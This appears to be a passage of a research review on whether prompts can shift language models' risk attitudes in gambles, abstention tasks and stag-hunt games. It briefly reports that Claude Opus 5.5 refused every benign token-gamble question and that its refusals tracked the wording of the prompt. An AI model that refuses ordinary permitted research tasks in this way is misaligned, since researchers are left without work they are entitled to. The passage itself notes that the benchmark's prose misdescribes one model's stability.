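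Researchers have tested instructions of this kind mainly on factual questions, where the risk is a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests of models should state how confident a model must be before it answers, and notes that existing models may or may not comply.

The results are mixed. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and told it to answer only if its confidence exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. It declined more often as the threshold rose, and the change was gradual. But it was far too cautious. On questions where its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, yet it was already declining half the time at a threshold of about 46%. (The researchers inferred its confidence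 from its answer probabilities, which may differ from the estimate it was supposed to make for itself.)

The gradual change in GPT-4o is an average over many questions. The researchers always took the most probable answer, so the model either answered or declined each question, and only the number it answered changed smoothly. The Brain Scan study instead shows the response to one investment question at a time. Averaging the choices over many gambles with different odds might also give a smooth change, even if the choice on each gamble flips abruptly.

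Wording can matter more than the threshold. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma declined more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100%. Someone who tried only the first wording would have concluded that Gemma couldn't follow a threshold.

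Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, found that Qwen3-14B responded even less to changes in the stated confidence threshold. On 200 trivia questions, the model answered 78% when told to answer only if its chance of being right was above 60%, and 75% when the threshold was 95%. In both cases, about 43% of its answers were wrong.

Stating the penalty for a mistake instead of a threshold doesn't solve the problem. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering nearly every question even when the penalty for an error was high enough that they should have declined most of them. Their agreement with the best policy was high for small penalties and then dropped abruptly. This can happen even if the model's behavior doesn't change abruptly, because agreement drops when the best policy switches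 to declining and the model keeps answering.

Gambles with stated odds should be easier, because the model only has to compare two numbers and doesn't have to judge its own knowledge. A direct test would vary both the threshold and the odds, and check whether the choice changes when the odds cross the threshold. If it does, the model can apply a rule, which is useful for building simulated players with known differences. The test would reveal little about how the model interprets "risk-averse", since the experimenter would already have translated the term into a threshold.

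## Why larger and newer models may settle on one answer

Some recent models give the same answer whatever the wording, but this doesn't prove that prompts no longer influence how they handle risk. A fixed answer can have two opposite causes. The model may apply one rule, such as choosing the higher expected value, regardless of the wording. Or it may follow a risk instruction so fully that every answer is already at one end of the scale, and a stronger instruction can't move it any further.

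### Two kinds of fixed behaviour

Suppose two models answer the eleven questions on the ladder, each offering a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. By default, both models choose the option with the higher expected value and take the sure amount in a tie. The rule-bound model does this even when the prompt specifies a risk attitude, while the obedient model shifts its choices as far as possible toward that attitude. The table shows how often each model would take the sure amount.

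| Prompt | Rule-bound model | Obedient model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 6 | 6 |
| Same question in other words | 6 | 6 |
| "You are risk averse" | 6 | 11 |
| "You are extremely risk averse" | 6 | 11 |
| "You are risk seeking" | 6 | 0 |

Rephrasing the question or changing "risk averse" to "extremely risk averse" can't distinguish a model that ignores risk instructions from one that follows them completely. Only comparing answers to the plain question with answers to one that names a risk attitude can tell them apart. Giving the same answer after rewording is therefore not evidence that a model ignores risk instructions, and a score stuck at one end of the scale may mean that the model followed its instruction completely.

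Real models can give stable answers when a prompt's format changes and still follow instructions about risk. The tuned models whose questionnaire scores came close to both ends of the scale were clearly following their instructions. GPT-5.5 belongs to a series that has become very stable under format changes, yet its investment choices changed sharply when it was told to be more risk-averse.

A fixed rule can also put a score at the end of a scale. A model that maximises expected value and trusts its partner enough would choose the stag in all 15 of Justus and Baber's layouts. On the token ladder, the same rule gives a score near the middle, which could still move in either direction.

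### The Rethink Priorities benchmark

The fullest evidence on rewording comes from a November 2026 benchmark by Mikaelson and colleagues. In the base prompt, the researchers tell the model that it is playing a choice game, offer it the gamble and the sure amount, and ask for A or B. They used 37 structural variants, which keep the information but change its form. Some replace "50% chance" with "5 in 10 times", some put the options in a table or a code block, and others rewrite the instructions in the voice of a lawyer, a drill sergeant or a hard-boiled detective. They also used 31 semantic variants, which add a sentence that shouldn't sway a settled preference, such as "It is a Tuesday" or "My poker group will see your answer."

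None of these variants states a risk attitude for the model to adopt. The closest ones only hint at one, for example by claiming that most people choose the uncertain option, so the results can't show whether a model would follow the prompt "You are risk averse".

Four recent models received the full set of rewordings. The first row gives the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent when the prompt stays the same. The other rows give the largest difference in certainty equivalent between versions of the prompt. All figures are in tokens.

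| What changes | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt repeated) | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Structural variants | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Semantic variants | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Questions together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

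Larger numbers mean less stability. Claude Opus 5 has the largest number in every row, so it is the least stable model here, though the accompanying text wrongly describes it as substantially more stable than the others. The figures for the structural and semantic variants cover only the 80% of results that varied least, so a zero there means that most wordings had no measurable effect, but a few could still have had one.

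The trend across generations comes from a narrower test. The researchers tested 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 and in three sizes, varying the answer format, option order, presentation and reasoning but leaving out the rewordings. The average certainty equivalent of the full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Under CRRA utility, 7.57 tokens corresponds to an r of about 0.29, which is moderate risk aversion.

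The smaller models approached neutral less directly. The mini version rose from 7.23 at GPT-4 to 10.02 at GPT-4.1, and the nano version fell from 8.97 at GPT-4 to 7.06 at GPT-5.4. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of neutral. Within each generation, the larger models were more stable, and with a few exceptions, each generation was more stable than the one before.

### Why 9.5 tokens counts as neutral

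A risk-neutral model has no preference between the gamble and a sure 10. The recent models take the sure amount in this tie, so they switch between 9 and 10 and score 9.5. A risk-neutral model that gambled in the tie would score 10.5.

The ladder can't locate the switch more precisely than that, and the researchers give a range of 9.02 to 9.98 for such a result. Under CRRA utility, an agent with any r from zero to about 0.13 would value the gamble at more than 9 tokens and at most 10, and could give the same eleven answers. So a score of 9.5 is compatible with both mild risk aversion and perfect neutrality.

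This coarseness can also make a model look more stable than it is. Suppose an added sentence lowers the certainty equivalent from 9.8 to 9.2. A model that always picks the option it values more will still choose the gamble over a sure 9 and a sure 10 over the gamble, so its score stays at 9.5. A model whose answers vary near the switching point would show most of the drop, even though the wording affected both models equally. Part of the gain in stability could therefore come from choices becoming less random, rather than from wording having less effect.

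### Whether the models are maximising expected value

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are stable because they increasingly answer by computing expected value. This calculation gives the same result however the problem is worded, which would explain why the scores became neutral and stable at the same time.

Their first piece of evidence is that the prompt's format affected the early GPT models as this account predicts. Those models were closer to risk-neutral when all eleven sure amounts appeared in one prompt, and when the prompt asked them to explain their thinking before answering. Both formats make it easier to compare the sure amount with the gamble's expected value.

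The second piece of evidence comes from realistic scenarios and complicates the hypothesis. In some, the bad outcome was just a lower number, such as less revenue or fewer trips. In others, it crossed a threshold with a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. Models were risk-averse in both. Changes to the prompt moved the certainty equivalent by 15% to 24% of the scale in three scenarios of the first kind, but by only 1% to 6% in three matched threshold scenarios. A model that refuses to cross the threshold is also applying a single rule, though it isn't maximising expected value. The researchers tentatively conclude that stability depends on having one clear rule to follow, whatever the rule is.

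The paper also compared the written reasoning of an older and a newer model from each of seven families. Two other language models classified the reasoning behind 13,538 choices of the option with the lower expected value. Most of the older models had calculated the expected value correctly but then chose based on the story instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, did this more often than their successors. When GPT-4o chose the option with the higher expected value, its reasoning left out the story 35% of the time, compared with 93% for GPT-5.6.

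So the newer models didn't become more consistent by learning arithmetic. This conflicts somewhat with the evidence from answer format, which suggests that the early GPT models needed help with the calculation. The two results may apply to different conditions, because a model that writes out its reasoning can do a sum that it can't do when it must answer at once. The researchers also acknowledge that written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what produced the answer.

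GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash are close to risk-neutral in almost every scenario, and investment is the clearest exception. One scenario asks the manager of a teachers' pension fund to choose between a guaranteed annual return and an even chance of 12% or 2%. Both models were strongly risk-averse, and their explanations mention the fund's duty to pay pensions and the harm of a shortfall.

Buchanan and Foster found the same caution in a more abstract investment task. They described each option by its expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary. A model could maximise expected value by picking the larger of two printed numbers, but all twelve models gave up some return to avoid variation. The models answered with a single token and no written reasoning, but the task required little calculation. An option's position in the list could also affect how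 strongly a model favoured it. Risk neutrality therefore seems to depend more on the task being a bare gamble than on the model.

### Beneficiaries, stakes and the Claude models

The prompt in the token game can also specify who receives the tokens. In one version the model decides for itself, and in the others it estimates what a human or another AI would prefer and then decides for that recipient. The table gives the certainty equivalents.

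| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |

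Five of the nine models were reliably more cautious when choosing for a human than for themselves. The prompt about a human is the closest the benchmark comes to a risk instruction, since most people are risk-averse and the model has to judge what a person would want. GPT-5.6 Sol still gave the neutral answer. It may not have inferred any caution from the word "human", or it may have done so without acting on it. A prompt that stated the risk attitude explicitly would help distinguish the two.

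Attaching a consequence to the tokens, such as extra computing power for an AI or $10 per token for a human, changed the choices of eight of the nine models, with GPT-5.6 Sol again the exception. Nearly all the reliable shifts were towards caution.

Raising the stakes did make the models more risk-averse. In a separate experiment, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, and the researchers raised that expected value from $10 to $10 million. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% of the expected value to avoid the gamble at $10 and about 15% at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from nothing to about 8%. For these gambles, giving up 5% implies an r of about 0.4 and giving up 15% an r of about 1.1, so no single CRRA curve fits a model's choices at both $10 and $10 million.

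The prompt in this experiment stated the gamble's expected value, so the models' growing caution can't come from miscalculating it. They may be reproducing the human tendency to take fewer risks with large sums, or their training may have taught them to be careful when stakes are high. Perfect stability on a 20-token gamble doesn't mean that a model maximises expected value in general. Two weaker models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutral at every stake.

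Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen realistic scenarios. In its explanations, it often gave the correct expected value and then argued that something else mattered more. In one scenario, an AI system chooses between making a fixed share of its decisions without human review and a gamble that sets the share at 80% or 10% with equal probability. Opus 5 preferred a certain 14% to the gamble, whose expected value is 45%, and wrote that it didn't value independence for its own sake. If a model doesn't see more independence as better, its low certainty equivalent doesn't measure its attitude to risk, because it would turn down the gamble however willing it was to take risks.

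Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of their main analysis. It refused every question about tokens for itself. In the independence scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first, so the refusals probably depended more on the wording than on the decision. An experimenter who recorded these refusals as cautious answers would mistake them for a fixed attitude to risk.

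### Less random choices

A model's answers can also become more uniform without any change in its attitude to risk. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each play a 90-choice gambling game 30 times. They then fitted a version of the logistic choice rule with separate numbers for risk aversion, loss aversion and sensitivity to differences in utility (b in the earlier formula).

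Sensitivity rose with every version, meaning that choices became less random. From GPT-4 onwards, the models also gambled more. Measured risk aversion did not change significantly (p = 0.074), though a modest trend is possible. The extra gambling came partly from a fall in loss aversion, the additional weight a player puts on losses. For example, an even chance of winning 50 points or losing 40 is worth 5 points on average. A player who counts losses one and a half times values it at 0.5 × 50 - 0.5 × 1.5 × 40 = -5 and turns it down, whereas a player who weighs gains and losses equally accepts.

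This supports part of Mikaelson and colleagues' account. Less random choice would make answers more repeatable, and on a ladder of whole tokens it would also hide small effects of wording. But less randomness can't explain why the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 to 9.49, because a higher b makes the switch sharper without moving it. Either the models' attitude to risk or their readiness to act on the expected value must also have changed.

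The two studies are only loosely comparable because they share just two model generations, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and the ladder contains no losses. Wang, Liu and colleagues also told the models to maximise their points, so the newer versions may have played closer to expected value partly because they followed that instruction better.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

Successive GPT models differ in so many ways that a trend across them doesn't show which difference caused it. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* offers a cleaner comparison, since its 20 models include pairs with the same number of parameters but different training. It sorts them into conversational and reasoning models. The reasoning models were trained to work through mathematical problems.

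The gambles were hard to judge without calculating. One pair offered a 33% chance of 100 or a 34% chance of 96, with expected values of 33 and 32.64. Among the best-known commercial models, the reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an expected-value maximiser. For the conversational models, the correlation was below 0.5. Reasoning models also gave nearly the same answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options or turned gains into losses.

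The matched pairs show the same split. The table gives the fitted sensitivity to differences in utility, with a maximum allowed value of 1,000.

| Pair | Conversational: gains / losses | Reasoning: gains / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 57 / 0.01 | 1,000 / 403 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 56 / 0.01 | 726 / 1,000 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 215 / 121 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

A value of 0.01 means the model chose between losses almost at random. The exact numbers are not very reliable because they come from only three pairs of gambles, each in a gain and a loss version, but the difference in each row is large.

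If calculation explains the stability, making the calculation harder should weaken it. The researchers tested this by replacing the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, so the model had to work out the odds itself. Every model's choices moved away from expected value. The shift was moderate for the commercial reasoning models and much larger for the conversational models and most of the open reasoning models. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the fitted sensitivity to gains fell from 1,000 to 7.

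Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most conversational models closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less. The prompt asked for both a choice and an explanation, so a model might have chosen first and then used the mathematics only to justify its choice.

Other studies suggest that different kinds of rewording have different effects. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, found that models including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when outcomes were worded as losses instead of gains. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports such an effect in all seven models it tested. The average effect was 0.363 on the study's measure of risk-taking, whether the prompts used fixed templates or conversational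 paraphrases.

Mikaelson and colleagues never reworded the gamble as a loss, so their near-zero figures apply only to paraphrase and small additions. Outside gambling, equivalent descriptions can produce an even wider gap. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem, and the share choosing the same option was 4.3% in one and 68.8% in the other.

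### A fixed contribution in a game about shared risk

Models can also settle on a rule that loses money. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had six copies of a model play a game about preventing a disaster. Each player starts with 40 units and, in each of ten rounds, can give 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund. If the fund reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, the disaster wipes out all savings with a probability p given in the prompt.

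If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 units and keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 units with probability 1-p, an average of 40(1-p). These outcomes have the same average value when p is 50%, so a risk-neutral group should pay nothing when p is lower and 20 units each when p is higher.

The table shows the average payment per player out of 40. The last three columns come from a version with more neutral wording and an instruction that only the model's own cash mattered.

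| Model | p = 0 | Average of p = 10% and 90% | Cash goal, p = 0 | Cash goal, p = 10% | Cash goal, p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Without the cash goal, every model except Grok paid nearly the same amount at every risk above zero. Four of the five models also paid when there was no risk, which no attitude to risk can justify, so they were probably dividing the target equally out of habit. Strong risk aversion could explain only the payments at risks above zero, because an agent with an r above about 0.85 prefers a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40. Neutral language alone barely changed this pattern of payments, and two paraphrases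 barely changed it for any model except Grok.

Three of the models mostly answered correctly when the researchers asked them separately which strategy paid more on average at a given risk, but they kept paying as before. The older models in the Rethink Priorities benchmark also got the expected value right but didn't act on it. So a model can answer consistently across paraphrases without maximising anything. A test of stability alone would give an excellent score to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose players split the target exactly in 99.7% of cases.

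Stating the goal changed the models' answers, although paraphrasing the prompt had not. Claude and Gemini almost stopped paying when the risk was zero, and GPT-5.6 Luna began to distinguish low risk from high. A default answer that survives rewording can therefore change when the prompt gives the model a goal, which is closer than rewording to what a risk instruction does.

Grok 4.20 reached the maximum score without any risk instruction. When Huynh and colleagues removed two hints about equal shares, it paid 40.0 units out of 40, so the results could not have shown whether other wording made it even more willing to pay.

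### Size, release date, reasoning and post-training

The phrase "larger and newer models" combines several possible causes. Parameter count may be one, since bigger GPT models were more stable within each generation. However, OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes, and the small versions may also have been trained differently. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, the Olmo reasoning models with 7 and 32 billion parameters had identical fitted values on gambles with stated odds. The larger open models did better when they had to work out the odds from past payoffs, so size may matter more as the calculation gets harder.

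Small models can also score as neutral, so neutrality is not a reliable sign of size. Qwen3-8B scored a neutral 9.50 on the token gamble. But on plain dollar gambles that could pay nothing, it took the sure amount on every rung down to the bottom of the ladder, without any instruction to be cautious. Testing the model only with tokens would have missed this floor effect.

Release date is a proxy for everything a company changed between two models, so it isn't itself a cause, and it isn't a reliable predictor either. In six of the seven families, the newer model chose the option with the lower expected value less often. But GLM-5.2 was more cautious than GLM-4.6 on plain gambles, and Llama 4 Maverick was more cautious than Llama 3.3.

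Reasoning could matter through what the model writes before it answers or through the training that taught it to reason. The trend towards neutrality appeared in the comparison of OpenAI models even with their built-in reasoning modes off, so it does not require long reasoning before answering. Training for reasoning remains a good candidate explanation, and the matched pairs are the best evidence for it.

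Post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant, includes reasoning training and much else. The Olmo developers released versions of their models from successive stages, so the stages can be compared. The reasoning version already chose consistently after the first stage, and two later stages made no systematic difference. The conversational version started from that same first-stage reasoning model but chose much less consistently after further training, so further training can evidently undo the behaviour. Differences between companies also suggest that training affects it, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are both recent and highly capable but respond very differently to context.

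It is unclear whether reasoning training also weakens the response to a risk instruction. One result hints that it might: the mathematics model Qwen2.5-MATH-7B shifted much less than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the personal finance questionnaire. But the mathematics model had little room to write out its thinking, and it may just have answered erratically. A better test would give both models in a matched pair the token ladder three times, first as it stands, then reworded, and then with "You are risk averse" added.

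## Changing payoffs, distances, grid size and answer format so that a shift can show

An instruction can change a model's risk attitude without changing any of its answers, because a choice between two options flips only when the attitude crosses a break-even point. In the grid stag hunt, that point depends on the payoffs and on the probability the model assigns to its partner joining. An experimenter can calculate it in advance and pick layouts in which a cautious player and a risk-neutral one would answer differently. Justus and Baber proposed varying the grid size to reduce their ceiling effect, but given this calculation, starting with the payoffs seems better.

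### When an instruction can flip the answer

Suppose a shared stag pays S points, a hare pays H points and a failed hunt pays nothing. The partner joins with probability p. Under CRRA utility with r below 1, the hare has a utility of H^(1-r)/(1-r), and the stag has an expected utility of p × S^(1-r)/(1-r). The divisor is the same on both sides, so the hunter should choose the stag when

p > (H/S)^(1-r).

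With payoffs of 5 and 1, the break-even probability is 0.20 for a neutral hunter, 0.45 for one with r = 0.5, and 0.09 for one with r = -0.5. An instruction that moves a neutral model to r = 0.5 can therefore change its answer only in layouts where the model estimates p to be between 0.20 and 0.45. For an instruction that moves it to r = -0.5, the estimate must be between 0.09 and 0.20.

A model that puts p at 0.8 in every layout will choose the stag under all three attitudes, so its risk index stays at -1 even if the instruction has changed r exactly as intended. This may describe Llama 3.1 8B and the recent models that nearly always choose the stag, but not Llama 3.1 70B, which chose both animals when it had no instruction.

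The calculation also casts doubt on whether risk aversion explains one of the sample answers that Justus and Baber print. With Purple one step from the stag, the model answers "Stag" without an instruction and "Hare" after "You are risk averse." If the model assigned an 80% chance to Purple joining, choosing the hare would require an r above 0.86. An agent that cautious would trade a 50% chance of winning $100 for less than a dollar. It seems more likely that the model matched the label "risk averse" to the hare, or that the instruction lowered its estimate of the chance that Purple would join.

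### Choosing payoffs to suit the model's expectations

Making the stag less valuable raises all the break-even probabilities. With a stag worth 2 points and a hare worth 1, the probabilities are 0.50 for the neutral hunter, 0.71 for r = 0.5 and 0.35 for r = -0.5. A model that puts p at 0.6 would now hunt the stag if neutral and take the hare if cautious. A model that puts p at 0.8 would still hunt the stag with all three attitudes, so the stag's value would have to be lower still for a shift to show.

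Other researchers already use payoffs with higher break-even points. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) describes a ten-player game that pays 20 for a stag and 12 for a hare, where the stag hunt succeeds only if all ten players join. Affonso used two versions in which the hare pays a little more when the partner goes for the stag. The table gives the break-even probability of a successful stag hunt for a cautious hunter (r = 0.5) and a bold one (r = -0.5).

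| Payoffs (a failed hunt pays 0) | Bold | Neutral | Cautious | Who takes the hare at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag 5, hare 1 (the grid game) | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.45 | Nobody |
| Stag 10, hare 3 (El Mir and colleagues) | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.55 | Nobody |
| Stag 2, hare 1 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.71 | Nobody |
| Stag 20, hare 12 (ten players) | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.77 | Nobody |
| Stag 4, hare 3 or 2 (Affonso, standard) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.84 | Cautious |
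| Stag 7, hare 5 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.85 | Cautious |
| Stag 5, hare 4 or 3 (Affonso, risky) | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.88 | Cautious |
| Stag 6, hare 5 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.91 | Cautious and neutral |

The ten-player game is harder than its row suggests, because all nine other players must join. If they decide independently, each must be about 94% likely to join before a neutral hunter should go for the stag.

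Payoffs of 5 and 1 leave a gap of 0.25 between the neutral and cautious break-even points, which is almost the widest possible (the maximum comes at 4 to 1). But the gap covers low probabilities, and the estimate of a model that trusts its partner will be above it. With payoffs of 7 and 5, the gap lies around 0.8 but is only 0.13 wide, so the experimenter needs a fairly good idea of the model's estimate before choosing the numbers.

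Multiplying both payoffs by ten wouldn't change the choices of an agent with CRRA utility, but recent models became more cautious at very high dollar stakes.

The zero payoff for a failed hunt can also hide a shift. Any agent with an r of 1 or more takes the hare unless the partner is certain to join, so changing "risk averse" to "extremely risk averse" may not change the choice. Adding one point to every payoff gives 6 for a shared stag, 2 for a hare and 1 for a failed hunt. The break-even point stays at 0.20 for a neutral agent, but is now 0.39 for r = 1 and 0.60 for r = 2. The drawback is a narrower gap between neutral and mildly cautious agents, since the break-even point for r = 0.5 falls from 0.45 to 0.29.

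The analysis so far assumes that the instruction changes r and leaves p fixed, but an instruction might change p instead. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) separates the two by comparing models against a cut-off rule, in which a player hunts the stag only if its estimate of the others' cooperation is high enough. Seeing less cooperation lowers that estimate and can change the action the rule implies, even though the payoffs are the same.

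### What a larger grid could do

On a grid with n cells per side, the longest distance between two cells is 2(n - 1) steps, which is 8 on the 5 by 5 grid and 18 on a 10 by 10 grid. A longer walk could make the hunt riskier, because the partner has more time to give up.

Suppose, for illustration, that Purple keeps to the hunt with a probability of 0.95 at each step, a number nobody has measured. The chance that Purple arrives is then 0.95^8 = 0.66 over the longest walk on the small grid and 0.95^18 = 0.40 over the longest walk on the large one. With payoffs of 5 and 1, a risk-neutral hunter goes for the stag in both cases. A hunter with r = 0.5, whose break-even point is 0.45, goes for the stag in the first case and takes the hare in the second, so only the large grid has a layout where the two hunters choose differently.

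The smallest grid that separates these two hunters is 9 by 9, where the longest walk is 16 steps. Separating the neutral hunter from a bold one takes a 17 by 17 grid, where the longest walk is 32 steps. But these sizes depend heavily on the invented probability that Purple keeps going at each step. If it were 0.99, Purple's chance of arriving after 18 steps would be 0.83, and the 10 by 10 grid would not separate any of the hunters. If it were 0.90, the original grid would already be large enough.

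Changing the payoff achieves the same thing more easily. With a stag worth 2, the cautious hunter's break-even point is 0.71. At 0.95 per step, Purple's chance of arriving drops below that after 7 steps, and the 5 by 5 grid allows layouts with 7 or 8 steps.

If Justus and Baber moved the hunters and animals to a larger grid, such as 10 by 10, but kept the four distances, their prompt would stay exactly the same, so at a temperature of zero the model would give the same answer.

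Longer distances may still have no effect unless the prompt makes distance matter. The original has no time limit, no penalty for moving and no chance that a player gives up, so a reasonable inference is that both hunters will eventually reach the stag, whether it is 3 steps away or 18.

In *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) simulated a stag hunt on a 20 by 20 grid. As in the grid game, a hare was worth 1 and each hunter's share of a stag was worth 5. The players were simple programs, not language models. Some planned for the highest expected reward, and others committed to one kind of prey. When a stag needed three hunters, groups with 10 steps needed many more committed stag hunters to do well than groups with 50 steps, because the planners had too little time to work out which prey the others were hunting. Raising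 the number of hunters a stag required also made cooperation harder, and at eight or more the planners did better by hunting hares. So a deadline or a larger hunting party can make hunting stags riskier without changing the payoffs, but a language model's choices would shift only if it took that added risk into account.

### Whether models can read a larger grid

A larger grid also gives the model more chances to misread it, and a misreading can be mistaken for a risk attitude. In the example with 0.95 per step, the cautious hunter goes for the stag at 15 steps and takes the hare at 16. A model that switches at the same point would look more cautious than it is if it counted 15 steps as 16, and bolder if it counted 16 as 15.

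Misreadings shrink the measured shift even when they go in both directions. If an instruction turns every answer from "Stag" to "Hare", the risk index should move from -1 to 1. If misreadings reverse one answer in five, it moves only from -0.6 to 0.6. The model then looks less responsive to the instruction than it is, and its answers without the instruction look more cautious than they are.

How often this happens depends on the model and on how the prompt presents the grid. In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) marked one cell on a board and asked models for its row and column. They gave every board both as an image and as lines of text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

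| Model | Text, 6 by 6 | Text, 12 by 12 | Image, 6 by 6 | Image, 12 by 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 98.3 | 100.0 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 83.3 | 76.7 | 42.9 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 96.7 | 61.7 | 40.4 | 8.8 |

The two commercial models each made one mistake in 60 on the larger text boards, so a text grid of that size is safe for them, but not for the small Qwen model, which got more than a third wrong. Printing row and column numbers beside the image raised GPT-6.1's accuracy on the large boards from 79.6% to 96.7%, which suggests that it had trouble counting cells rather than recognising them. On one set of images, three quarters of the larger Qwen model's wrong answers named a cell directly next to the right one, an error that changes a distance by exactly one step.

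Comparing distances is harder than locating one cell. In *Stuck in the Matrix*, Bai, Cohen and colleagues (2025) asked models which of seven letters on a text grid was nearest to an X and which was farthest. A hunter must make a similar comparison between a hare and a stag. On the five smallest grids, from 10 by 10 to 30 by 30, GPT-4o was right 44% of the time, GPT-4.1 76%, and Claude 3.7 without extended thinking 96%. On the five largest, up to 200 by 200, they scored 0%, 8% and 40%. In about half the errors, the model read the positions correctly but then got the arithmetic wrong. These models are well behind current ones, and no stag hunt needs 200 cells per side, but GPT-4o made enough errors on even the smallest grids that it would have been a poor choice for a hunt drawn as a map.

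Whole routes are harder still. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026) asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B to give the complete path through a maze in one answer. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the three, solved 96% of the 3 by 3 mazes but 6% of the 10 by 10 ones. On the 10 by 10 mazes, the models still answered many single questions correctly, such as which way the goal lay. They also chose the right branch at a junction 48% of the time when asked about it alone but only 30% along a route, so part of the failure came from losing track of a long plan.

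Newer or stronger models do better on larger grids. In *MazeEval* (2025), most models' success fell sharply at around 9 by 9, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved every maze up to 15 by 15. Larger grids did not reduce accuracy when the question concerned only one move. *Foundation Models as World Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4, given a detailed description of the rules, predicted the result of an action with 100% accuracy on 5 by 5, 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 text grids.

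These results favour the way Justus and Baber present the game. They give the model four distances, so it does not have to count or read a map. Jiang and colleagues also found that lists of coordinates worked better overall than drawn maps or images, and stating the distances means the model does not have to work them out from coordinates either. An experimenter can therefore lengthen the distances without adding much spatial difficulty, as long as the prompt still states them as numbers.

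### Answers with more than two values

Choice probabilities can reveal a shift too small to change a one-word answer. They are easiest to compare as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "Hare" divided by the probability of "Stag". Under the logistic choice rule, the log-odds are proportional to the difference in utility, so they have no upper or lower limit. A rise in the probability of "Hare" from 1% to 10% is the same shift in log-odds as a rise from 50% to 92%, but only the second rise changes the one-word answer.

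If a company hides the scores, researchers can sample the model's answers repeatedly instead, but this is less precise. If a model answers "Stag" 50 times out of 50, its probability of choosing the hare could still be as high as about 6%. An instruction that raised this probability from 0.1% to 3% would probably go unnoticed.

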